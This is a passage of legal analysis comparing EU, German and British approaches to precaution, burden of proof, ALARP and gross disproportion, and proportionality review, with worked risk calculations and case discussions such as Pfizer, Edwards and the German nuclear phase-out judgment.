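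In a parallel case about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics, the court was more lenient with the institutions. Although nobody had asked the scientific committee for an opinion on that product, the court accepted that the institutions could use what they knew about related antibiotics and exclude every feed additive also used in human medicine. An authority can therefore sometimes restrict a whole class of products without separate evidence on each.

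### The Commission's criteria and provisional measures

In February 2000, while *Pfizer* was pending, the European Commission published a communication on how it used the precautionary principle. The court later treated parts of it as an accurate statement of the law that had already applied in 1998. Once the scientific assessment has shown that a precautionary measure may be necessary, the measure should:

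- be proportionate to the chosen level of protection;
- not discriminate between comparable situations;
- be consistent with measures already taken in similar fields;
- follow an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting;
- remain subject to review as new scientific data appear;
- make clear who has to produce the evidence for a fuller assessment.

The last two criteria belong together, because a review achieves little if nobody has done any research since the ban. Under world trade law, the state must do both. Ferri's *The ‘Antechamber’ of Emergencies* describes a 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health that lets governments act on insufficient evidence only provisionally. They must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

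A provisional restriction can continue for as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, because the Commission tied the duration of such measures to the state of the science and not to a date. The regulation against virginiamycin described the ban as an interim measure that the Council could reconsider after further investigation. The EU never lifted that ban, and from 2006 it also banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters. A legislature that wants a restriction to end unless someone renews it has to include an expiry date.

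### How a licence moves the burden

According to the Commission, businesses must do the scientific work where a law requires authorisation before sale, because the legislature has reversed the burden of proof. Without such a law, the authority or the users normally have to show that the product is dangerous. The Commission thought an authority could place the burden on a producer in some cases, but rejected this as a general rule.

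How much evidence is needed, and who must supply it, matters a great deal for medicines. Suppose a company has tested a new painkiller on 3,000 patients and two of them developed liver failure. The drug may have caused it, or the two cases may be a coincidence.

Under the EU's licensing system, which covers Germany, a company must submit studies of a drug's quality, safety and efficacy before it can sell the drug. Expert assessors then judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If two cases of liver damage leave them unsure, they can ask for more data, and the company must decide whether a larger trial is worth the money. If the company does not resolve the doubt, the authority can refuse the licence without showing that the drug harms the liver. Britain's medicines regulator works in essentially the same way.

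Now suppose the law requires no licence and only lets an agency ban dangerous medicines. The company starts selling at once. The agency has to find out about the two cases, investigate them and support its suspicion with more than conjecture. Two unexplained illnesses may not be enough, and while the agency looks for more, people keep taking the drug. The company has little reason to pay for a trial that might end its sales. The burden of proof therefore also affects how much evidence anyone collects.

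#### Blaise and the applicant's own studies

Applicants who supply the evidence may be tempted to skew it in their favour. A French criminal case brought this concern before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). On 27 September 2016 a man named Blaise and 20 other people entered shops in the Ariège, in south-western France, and damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate. When prosecuted, they argued that they had acted out of necessity and in accordance with the precautionary principle. The criminal court in Foix asked the CJEU whether the EU's pesticide regulation was compatible with that principle, given that manufacturers test their own products.

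The CJEU (2019) upheld the regulation, holding that placing the burden of proof on applicants serves precaution because it ensures that pesticides are not presumed harmless. The authorities must examine the applicant's studies critically, though they need not commission a second set of tests. They must disregard tests unless there is evidence that a reliable institution carried them out by accepted methods. They must also consider contrary research and may not automatically give the applicant's studies more weight. If the applicant has not met the required standard, the authorities must refuse the application.

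The court also required evidence sufficient to exclude, given current scientific and technical knowledge, the risk that the product causes cancer or is toxic in the long term. A cursory test of the finished product is not enough. The assessment must cover the known combined effects of the ingredients as well as those of each active substance.

#### Bayer and the reopening of an approval

A licence does not settle the burden of proof permanently. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides it had earlier approved, because of the risk to bees. According to Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021), farmers could no longer use them on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals, but could still treat other crops such as sugar beet. Bozzini and Stokes's *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids* (2018) records that Bayer and Syngenta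 challenged the restrictions in court that August. Bayer lost at first instance and appealed.

On 6 May 2021 the CJEU dismissed the appeal and confirmed that the Commission could restrict the substances on crops attractive to bees despite scientific uncertainty, according to *CJUE (Union européenne), 6 mai 2021, Bayer CropScience AG et Bayer AG* (2021), a summary by the French environmental group Notre Affaire à Tous. A Bayer spokesperson complained to Insurance Journal that the judgment gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, even if it was not new.

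The complaint is fair about reviews, since the pesticide regulation lets the Commission reopen an approval at any time. But to restrict the substance, the Commission must then conclude, on the basis of a scientific assessment, that the approval criteria are no longer met. The main loss for a licence holder is that its licence is less secure. In *Pfizer*, the company had argued that once a product has a licence, the authorities must prove it dangerous before withdrawing it. The court required them only to show that they had carried out a thorough assessment and had enough scientific information to conclude that there was a risk. A licence holder is thus in a better position than a new applicant, but a worse one than the maker of a product that never needed a licence.

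### Whether anyone can prove safety

Pfizer also raised the familiar objection that nobody can prove a complete absence of risk, and called the demand for such proof a *probatio diabolica* (devil's proof). Kühn (2006), in *Die Entwicklung des Vorsorgeprinzips im Europarecht*, reports the further criticism that such an unworkable demand would deprive the principle of any effect.

The objection is correct about zero risk, and in *Pfizer* even the Council agreed that the authorities could not demand it. However, a regulator can instead set a level of assurance for a licence, and an applicant can meet it. If none of the 3,000 patients in the painkiller trial had suffered liver failure, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that the drug causes it in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ,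 which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The company would need a trial of about 30,000 people to bring the figure down to 1 in 10,000, and no trial could bring it down to zero.

This reply works only if a test can measure the feared harm. Such a test exists for liver failure, but in *Pfizer* the decisive experiment on the spread of antibiotic resistance was practically impossible, so whichever side had to supply it would have lost. A legislature that demands proof of safety when nobody knows how to test for the harm in effect imposes a ban. It can avoid this by specifying other evidence it will accept, such as results from small-scale, supervised use.

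### Why courts defer and what they still check

Whatever the standard and burden of proof, judges mostly let the expert authority decide whether the evidence is sufficient. In *Pfizer*, the court reasoned that the treaty had entrusted complex scientific assessments to the EU institutions, so judges could intervene only against a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion. German judges have reviewed risk assessments with similar restraint since *Wyhl*.

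There is also a democratic reason, because politicians answer to voters for the risks they accept. The same argument limits the power of scientists. The court observed that the members of the committee on animal nutrition had scientific legitimacy, but that this was not enough to justify the exercise of public authority. Segnana considers this division of labour correct.

The courts are stricter about how an authority reached its decision, so that deference does not allow it simply to assert a risk. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, describes precaution as an inner limit on the EU institutions' discretion. Judges ask whether the authority examined all the relevant data carefully and impartially. An institution that rejects its experts' conclusions has to explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to theirs. In *Pfizer*,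 the Council and the Commission pointed out that a standing committee of national officials had studied the rat experiment. The court refused to count this as scientific advice, because the committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The court upheld the ban only because the institutions already knew enough from other sources to assess the study themselves.

Procedure can also decide a licensing case. In 2018 the Commission refused to authorise Aplidin, a drug against a bone marrow cancer, after a negative opinion from the European Medicines Agency's experts. The General Court annulled the refusal because it doubted that the procedure guaranteed the experts' impartiality. Germany and Estonia appealed, and the litigation at that stage concerned who had advised the agency rather than whether the drug worked. According to IEU Monitoring, the General Court had wrongly equated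 experts from a university hospital with employees of a pharmaceutical company.

The leading British example concerns pesticide spraying. Georgina Downs, who lived next to sprayed fields in Sussex, argued that the government's safety assessments underestimated how much pesticide residents breathed in over the years. In 2005 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, concluded that a link between spraying and ill health was plausible and recommended unsprayed strips five metres wide beside homes. The government's Advisory Committee on Pesticides disagreed, and ministers followed its advice. In November 2008 the High Court ruled for Downs and found that she had produced solid evidence of harm to residents.

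The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in July 2009, in *Downs v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*. It held that the judge had replaced the government's evaluation of the science with his own, when he should have asked only whether the government had made a manifest error. Ministers had taken expert advice, considered the Royal Commission's report and given reasons for rejecting its recommendation.

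In both *Downs* and *Pfizer*, official scientific bodies had disagreed about a plausible but unproven harm to health. The British government chose the less cautious view in *Downs*, the Council chose the more cautious one in *Pfizer*, and the courts let both decisions stand.

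## Reasonable practicability and the British weighing of cost against risk

In *Pfizer* and *Downs*, public authorities decided how much risk was acceptable, and judges reviewed how they had made that decision. Under British workplace safety law, the business that creates the risk decides first. It must work out what more it could do to protect people, and do it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

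### The duties in the 1974 Act

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 sets the same standard for protecting anyone else the business may affect, such as the neighbours of a chemical works. Neither section lists particular machines or substances, so both apply to a new hazard as soon as an employer creates it. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act in many workplaces, noted in its January board papers that employers must also manage workplace risks from their use of AI (HSE, 2026).

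Section 6 requires anyone who designs or manufactures equipment for use at work to carry out any research needed to discover the risks it poses, and to eliminate or minimise them so far as is reasonably practicable. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to look for evidence of harm even when their products need no licence, although the duty does not cover risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

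Breaking these duties is a crime. The prosecution must show that the employer exposed people to a risk. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40*, the employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In 1975, an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because he reasoned that defendants would already have considered the practicable precautions as part of their duty, according to Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*. Defendants later argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence, but the Court of Appeal upheld it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). That ruling appears to have settled conflicting decisions in the lower courts, according to *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, a note by the law firm CMS.

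The burden of proof therefore favours the people at risk, but they cannot easily bring a case themselves. The Act bars claims for damages based on its general duties, and in England and Wales a private person needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to prosecute. Residents like the families in *Duddridge* would have to persuade the regulator to act for them.

### Edwards and gross disproportion

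The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", and its meaning comes from an older mining case. Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised mines. Mining law required the board to secure a roadway's roof and sides unless this was not reasonably practicable. The board objected to the cost of shoring up every roadway.

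The Court of Appeal ruled for the widow in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Lord Justice Asquith said the mine owner had to weigh the risk, before any accident happened, against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner could leave the risk in place only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to it.

In symbols, an employer must adopt a safety measure if

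C ≤ D × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the harm it prevents, and D is the disproportion factor. Setting D at 1 gives an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure is worth taking if the benefits at least equal the costs. Under *Edwards*, D is greater than 1. If it is 3, the employer has to spend up to £3 to prevent £1 worth of harm. One justification for tilting the scales is that the employer makes the estimate and pays for the measure while other people run the risk, so an even balance would reward employers who underestimate the danger.

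No court has fixed a value for D, and inspectors rarely need one. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for its inspectors, treats the test as mainly qualitative. (ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the everyday name for the same standard.) The operator has to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and explain why it should not have to. It cannot argue that it lacks the money, because ONR ignores a company's ability to pay and holds large and small operators to the same standard.

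For familiar hazards, established good practice usually settles both questions. A builder who puts up standard guard rails does not have to calculate the value of preventing each fall. For a novel activity, inspectors treat good practice as a starting point and expect a more detailed argument from first principles. The legal standard is the same, but the employer has more to prove.

### The Science Museum and the possibility of danger

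Employers also need to know how certain a danger must be before they have to weigh it. In the early 1990s the trustees of the Science Museum in London were prosecuted under section 3 because their poorly maintained air-conditioning equipment contained the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease. They argued that the prosecution had to prove that the bacteria had escaped into the air, where passers-by could inhale them.

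The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1993 and upheld the conviction. It held that "risk" in section 3 means a possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had been in actual danger. The Act is meant to prevent harm, and inspectors could do little if they had to wait until the bacteria reached the street.

This decision is compatible with *Duddridge*, in which judges soon afterwards treated a possible increase in childhood leukaemia as too weak to oblige a minister to act, because the two cases involved different kinds of uncertainty. Everyone agreed that the museum's bacteria could kill, and only their route to the public was in doubt. In *Duddridge*, nobody had established that the cables' electromagnetic fields harmed anyone. The German Constitutional Court made a similar distinction between a nuclear reactor, whose hazard was undisputed, and the collider.

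The Science Museum case is therefore strong authority for acting on a known hazard that may never reach anyone, but weaker authority for acting on a suspected hazard. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable in both situations. ONR tells its inspectors that a mere possibility of harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable.

### The European Commission's challenge

The European Commission thought the British standard protected workers too little. A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and let member states relax that responsibility only for events that were exceptional, or both unusual and unforeseeable. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers escape liability for dangers they could foresee and prevent, because prevention was expensive.

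On 14 June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the action in *Commission v United Kingdom*. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British clause fell short of the directive's requirements. The British standard remained intact, but the court did not rule on how much an employer should spend to save a life.

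### The three regions of risk

The gross disproportion test determines when an employer may stop adding safety measures, but some activities may still be too dangerous at that point. The question came up at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE produced the first version in February 1988. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to all industries. It sorts risks into three regions according to one person's chance of dying from them in a year.

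| Region | Yearly risk of death | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity should not go on, whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The employer must reduce the risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The legal duty continues, but regulators do not usually press for more |

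The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because other people impose the risk on the public, whereas workers at least get a job in return.

These numbers are policy, and the Act contains only the duty to do what is reasonably practicable. An employer that has done so complies with sections 2 and 3 even if a high risk remains. Regulators also apply the upper limit with some flexibility. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written for the government, ONR may let an existing plant keep running above one of ONR's upper levels if no improvement is practicable in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk quickly. However, two of those levels are legal dose limits, which operators must always meet.

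Unlike the German standards, which are expressed in words, these figures make decisions easier to predict and criticise, but they are useful only if someone can estimate the chance of death.

### A worked example

To weigh a safety measure's benefit against its cost, officials need a monetary value for preventing a fatality. They derive it from what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure does not entitle anyone to kill an identified person for that amount. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, and official values have since risen with prices and incomes to roughly £2 million or somewhat more.

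Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there, which is the upper limit for the public. A new containment system would cut this annual risk to 1 in 100,000 for 20 years.

- The yearly risk falls by 9 in 100,000 per person, which is 0.09 expected deaths a year among 1,000 people.
- Over 20 years, the system averts 1.8 deaths.
- At £2 million each, this benefit is worth £3.6 million, if a life saved in the last year counts as much as one saved in the first.
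- With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator must install the system if it costs up to £10.8 million.

An operator quoted £7 million could refuse to pay under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the 1974 Act requires it to pay if 3 is the right factor.

The result depends heavily on the starting risk. If the same system cut a risk of 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, it would avert only 0.018 deaths, and the operator would not have to spend more than £108,000. A factor of 3 could also be too low for people who already face a 1 in 10,000 risk, because at the upper levels of risk ONR expects a very high disproportion between cost and benefit before an operator may refuse an improvement.

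### Where the arithmetic fails

#### Unknown probabilities

Engineers can use data from thousands of valves to estimate how often a common type fails. For a new process, they may have only models and guesses. Suppose the containment system still removes nine-tenths of the risk, but experts put the original yearly risk anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. The most the operator must spend is then between £108 million and £10,800. The calculation is correct at both ends, but the operator cannot use it to decide whether to buy the system.

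In such cases HSE gives more weight to how bad the harm could be than to how likely it is. Its example is the release of genetically modified organisms, where the nature and scale of the risk were very uncertain. HSE also prefers removing a hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous substance, to controlling it with equipment. It does not accept that a business may pursue an activity just because control measures exist. For example, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl would not have received a British licence, because water turning to steam in its core could make the reactor unstable.

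This is a sensible way to choose between designs, but it does not show how much spending is enough. Reasonable foreseeability and ILGRA's demand for a good reason can exclude far-fetched disasters, but they do not set a spending limit either.

#### Very large accidents

The calculation adds up expected deaths, so it treats a thousand accidents that each kill one person the same as one accident that kills a thousand. Suppose 5,000 people live near a tank, and each year the tank has a 1 in 2 million chance of rupturing and killing them all. Each resident's risk is in the broadly acceptable region. Over 20 years the expected loss is 0.05 deaths, valued at £100,000, so with a factor of 3 the operator would have to spend at most £300,000 to remove the danger completely. Many people would think that too little to protect a town.

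A disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. It can destroy a community and people's trust in the authorities that were supposed to prevent the disaster. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats these effects as "societal concerns", which matter most when it decides whether to regulate a new and unfamiliar hazard. HSE's assessment may be much broader than the one it expects from an employer, which deals mainly with the employer's own business.

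HSE also has one numerical benchmark, which treats an accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The tank is well within this limit. The same threshold applies whether the accident could kill 50 people or 50,000. Chemical Industry Journal's *Risk and Tolerability Criteria* finds the guidance clearer on individual risk than on risk to society. This is a serious gap for a technology whose worst accident could be far larger than any on record.

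#### Benefits for other people

The calculation for the containment system weighs the cost of safety against the lives saved. It does not account for who benefits from the plant. The limit is £10.8 million even if the plant's customers live hundreds of miles away and the 1,000 neighbours who bear the risk gain nothing.

The calculation also doesn't cover whether the plant should exist. For nuclear power, HSE confined itself to the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. This restriction can work against a useful project. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce estimates that one of the reactors at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, but regulators cannot consider this in individual decisions. If a safety requirement delays the reactor, the calculation leaves out the harm to people who breathe the gas plants'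 fumes in the meantime.

Such matters are left out for good reason. A safety inspector has no mandate to decide how much cheap electricity is worth to the country, and an operator that could plead national benefit would routinely do so. The general duties are therefore better at making an accepted activity safer than at deciding whether to accept it. Parliament or a minister normally has to make that decision.

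### The dispute over nuclear safety

Critics of the British standard used to say that it demanded too little of employers. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made the opposite complaint in November 2025, arguing that ALARP had come to require ever lower risks in the nuclear industry for negligible benefit.

Its best example is a radiation target. ONR started from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million per year. It assumed that a dose of one sievert adds 5 per cent to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, however small. Dividing 1 in a million by 5 per cent gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside the site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

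Defenders reply that the target only marks the point at which inspectors should stop pressing for improvements. The Taskforce found that operators and regulators nevertheless treat it as something to achieve. The Taskforce also describes how inspectors questioned the position of the spent fuel pool in a proven Japanese reactor design, citing a limit used at Sizewell B. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

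These cases are good evidence that people have applied the standard badly, but weaker evidence against the standard itself. If the alternatives to the fuel pool were grossly disproportionate, as the Taskforce says, *Edwards* already entitled the company to refuse them. Operators often gave way because arguing with the regulator seemed more expensive than complying, and a new legal test would not necessarily change that.

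The Taskforce still wants ministers to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, considering several aspects of the risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, cites in support the Supreme Court's 2011 judgment in *Baker v Quantum*, which called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed essentially the same test to the Taskforce. In the example above, if "proportionate" meant that cost should roughly match benefit, the operator could turn down the £7 million containment system.

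In March 2026 the UK government promised regulations to clarify proportionality under the 1974 Act, and said that it would consult on options that did not reduce the protection of workers and the public. The ministerial statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), shows that ministers meant the change for the nuclear sector. They also said that the expert panel on nuclear risk would not reconsider the numerical boundaries for other industries. HSE is revising its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

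The panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the promised clarifications, including risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. Until ministers change the test, a nuclear operator that rejects a safety measure because of its cost must show gross disproportion.

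## Proportionality compared with cost-benefit analysis

A nuclear operator that rejects a safety measure has to justify its decision by comparing the measure's cost with the danger. If the state imposes a restriction, the operator can make the state justify it. In Germany, and in many British cases, a court will then test the restriction for proportionality by asking whether it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary, and does not burden people excessively for what it achieves. An economist would more likely use cost-benefit analysis, which compares the total gains and losses for everyone.

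The Basic Law does not mention proportionality, but according to *Balancing in Constitutional Adjudication*, a collection of course readings, the Federal Constitutional Court regards it as indispensable to a state under the rule of law. *Proportionality Balancing* (2008), a law journal article, explains that the test begins only when someone can plausibly argue that a government measure infringes a right. A taxpayer who merely thinks a safety rule wastes money cannot invoke the test, although an economist would take the complaint seriously.

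### The four steps in the Pharmacy judgment

In the 1950s Bavaria restricted the number of pharmacies, partly to keep existing ones profitable. A pharmacist who wanted to open one in Traunreut complained to the Constitutional Court, which struck down the restriction on 11 June 1958. According to Huber, the judgment first made proportionality a constitutional principle, and every German law student reads it in the first semester. Later judgments arranged the reasoning into four steps, which this case illustrates clearly.

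- Legitimate aim: the law must pursue a purpose that the constitution allows. Protecting patients is such a purpose, but protecting established pharmacists from competition is not. Bavaria's better argument was that pharmacists short of money might become careless or sell drugs too freely.
- Suitability: the measure must be capable of helping. A limit on competition might ease the financial pressure on pharmacists, and the court does not ask for more than that.
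- Necessity: there must be no milder means that would work equally well. Bavaria could inspect pharmacies and regulate the sale of drugs without keeping qualified people out of the trade.
- Balance: the burden must not be excessive compared with the gain. The law shut a trained pharmacist out of his profession in that town, and nobody could show that an additional shop would endanger anyone's health.

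The third step rules out restrictions that add a burden without adding a benefit. If inspections protect patients as well as a ban on new pharmacies does, the ban deprives the pharmacist of his livelihood without making the public any safer. The fourth step is harder because something of value is lost whichever way the court decides.

The judgment also set a standard of evidence that seems hard to reconcile with precaution. If a law keeps people out of a profession for reasons they cannot influence, such as the number of existing shops, the state must point to a demonstrable or highly probable danger to an exceptionally important public good. A suspicion that scientists can neither confirm nor rule out would not meet that standard. If the standard applied to every restriction on business, most of the precautionary law that Germany adopted from the 1970s onwards would be unconstitutional.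 The court's treatment of nuclear power shows why that law is constitutional.

### Ending a technology

When Germany's parliament decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, it limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on a total operating life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer unused amounts from older plants to newer ones. In 2010, a new government raised the limits. Winter (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany*, reports that the increase was enough to run reactors built before 1980 for about eight more years and newer ones for fourteen.

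In March 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Within days, the German government took the seven oldest reactors off the grid for three months and kept an eighth, already out of service, from restarting. That summer, parliament cancelled the 2010 extension and, for the first time, set a date by which each reactor had to close. Winter notes that state elections were imminent and that the governing parties feared heavy losses. The energy companies regarded the law as an expropriation and wanted around €19 billion, according to DW's *Limiting nuclear industry greed*.

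#### Whether parliament needed new evidence

The companies had a good argument. In late 2010 parliament had considered the remaining risk of German reactors acceptable for another twelve years on average. A few months later it considered the same risk unacceptable, although Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German plants.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) rejected this argument. The court held that parliament may aim to remove residual risk as fast as possible, even if only its willingness to accept that risk has changed. Permitting a high-risk technology is a political decision that may depend on whether society accepts it, and parliament may respond to an accident abroad that frightens voters.

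The court limited the weight it gave to public fear. Any substantial interference with fundamental rights needs sufficiently weighty reasons, based on dangers or risks that people can realistically recognise behind the fear. A change in public values alone will often not justify a sudden reversal that destroys protected investments. Nuclear power was a special case because an accident was extremely unlikely but could cause extremely widespread damage. In the court's view, evaluating such a risk depends particularly on political judgment.

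The law also passed the next two steps. The court found it suitable because it would end nuclear power sooner, even though reactors across the border would still expose Germans to some risk. It was almost inevitable that the court would also find the law necessary, because parliament had defined its aim as ending nuclear power at the earliest possible date, and any milder law that let reactors run longer would by definition have been less effective. A legislature can thus make the necessity step easy to pass by stating its aim in absolute terms, which leaves balancing as the main check on the law.

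#### Who had to bear the loss

At the balancing stage, the court considered where each of the companies' losses came from and how far the company had been entitled to rely on the old law, rather than treating the losses as a single sum.

| What the companies lost | Result |
|---|---|
| The extra electricity granted in 2010, more than 1,804 terawatt-hours | No compensation |
| Electricity from the 2002 allocation that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce in their own plants, roughly 81 to 88 terawatt-hours | Parliament had to provide compensation, longer operating times or some other settlement |
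| Investments made in reliance on the extension between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011 | Parliament had to provide an appropriate settlement |

The companies received no compensation for by far their largest loss, that of the 2010 extension. They had done little to deserve the extension, which was granted for political reasons, and had held it too briefly to build their business around it. By contrast, parliament had granted the 2002 allocation to make the original phase-out fair, and the companies were entitled to rely on it.

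The court also objected to how the law distributed the burden. E.ON and EnBW had more time than they needed to use up their 2002 allocations, while RWE and Vattenfall had too little. One of Vattenfall's plants, Krümmel, had to close after about 27 years, although parliament had intended every reactor to run for 32. No safety finding justified the difference. Letting RWE and Vattenfall produce the missing electricity would have added about eight and a half reactor-years of operation. The 2002 allocations came to about 262 reactor-years in total, so the effect on public safety would have been very small.

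None of this amounted to expropriation, which in German law requires the state to acquire the property for itself or someone else. The state had only restricted what the owners could do with their plants. Compensation for such restrictions is exceptional, and parliament must first try to make the law proportionate through exemptions or transitional periods. An owner faced with an excessive restriction must challenge it rather than accept it and claim compensation.

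The court later told Germany to rework its compensation scheme completely, according to Abravito's *German Constitutional Court rules in favour of Vattenfall*. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the four companies about €2.4 billion.

The judgment explains how precaution can be compatible with the Pharmacy case. A pharmacist's choice of profession is part of his personal freedom, whereas the court thought that a corporation's property in a nuclear plant did little to serve personal freedom. The plant also supplied energy to the whole population and exposed everyone to extreme risks, so parliament had particularly broad discretion. Parliament therefore needs less evidence of danger to restrict a technology that has greater effects on the whole population.

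### The British version

British judges use a similar test, which came to them through European law. UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) traces it to German administrative law, although the English wording draws heavily on a Canadian case. The leading British case on the test concerns an Iranian bank.

In October 2009 the Treasury barred the British financial sector from doing business with Bank Mellat, which it suspected of helping Iran's nuclear programme. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allowed such an order if the Treasury reasonably believed that the development of nuclear weapons in a foreign country posed a significant risk to British interests. The order would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved it, and could last no more than a year. Lord Sumption's judgment in the UK Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013) gives the bank's estimate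 of its lost revenue as about $25 million a year.

The court had to answer four questions:

- Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a protected right?
- Does the measure have a rational connection to the objective?
- Could the government have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective?
- Do the measure's effects on people's rights outweigh its likely contribution to the objective?

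The third question is looser than the German test of necessity. A German court compares the measure only with equally effective alternatives, whereas a British court can also consider one that achieves slightly less. Lord Reed, who formulated the questions, warned judges not to take this too far, quoting an American judge's remark that any judge with some imagination could think of something a little less drastic.

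The bank won by five votes to four in the UK Supreme Court. The majority accepted that banks can be used to finance weapons, but saw this as a risk of banking in general, which comparable Iranian banks also posed. The Treasury could not explain why it had singled out this one. The minority thought the Treasury had good reasons and deserved a wide margin of judgment. By six votes to three, the court also held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before making the order. An agency that halts one company's product while leaving equally risky rivals on the market could lose for the same reasons.

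#### When it applies

A British court applies the full proportionality test when a measure interferes with a right under the European Convention on Human Rights, or when a statute requires proportionality, as the 2008 Act did. The Convention protects companies' possessions, so the test applies to many restrictions on business. In other cases, courts usually apply ordinary judicial review. Courts cannot set aside an Act of Parliament, so they mainly use the test to review what ministers and agencies do.

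How strictly judges apply the proportionality test depends on the subject. The UK Supreme Court returned to the four questions in 2025 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects*, 2025). The government had frozen a British businessman's assets because of his links to the Russian elite, and had detained another man's yacht. In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the judges said they had to decide for themselves whether a measure was proportionate, but they gave ministers wide discretion on national security and upheld both decisions. The government only had to show that each measure, alongside all the others, made some plausible contribution to restraining Russia.

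Lord Leggatt, dissenting on the frozen assets, saw no rational connection between freezing them and ending the war. He thought judges abdicate their responsibility when they defer to ministers on whether a restriction strikes a fair balance. His objection matters for precaution because the evidence for an early restriction is weak almost by definition. If courts always accept a plausible contribution to the aim, they will rarely stop a minister who acts on thin evidence. But if they demand more, they may block precautionary restrictions in the cases legislatures designed them for.

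### Alexy's weight formula

The final balance has attracted the most criticism in both countries. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for weighing one right against another, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of habit. Robert Alexy, the German legal philosopher who distinguished rules from principles, tried to show that the weighing has a structure. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses it as a formula:

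W = (I₁ · W₁ · R₁) / (I₂ · W₂ · R₂)

The top line describes the freedom that the state wants to restrict, and the bottom line the good that it wants to protect.

- I₁ is how severely the measure would interfere with the freedom. I₂ is how severely the protected good would suffer without the measure. Each scores 1 if the effect is light, 2 if it is moderate and 4 if it is serious.
- W₁ and W₂ are the abstract weights, meaning how important the freedom and the protected good are in general, apart from the case at hand. They also score 1, 2 or 4. Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
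- R₁ and R₂ are how reliable the evidence is for each of the two effects. Reliable evidence scores 1, plausible evidence ½, and an assumption that is merely not evidently false ¼.
- W is the weight of the freedom compared with that of the protected good in this case.

If W is greater than 1, the freedom prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If W is less than 1, the measure is justified. If W is exactly 1, the balance does not settle the matter and the legislature may choose.

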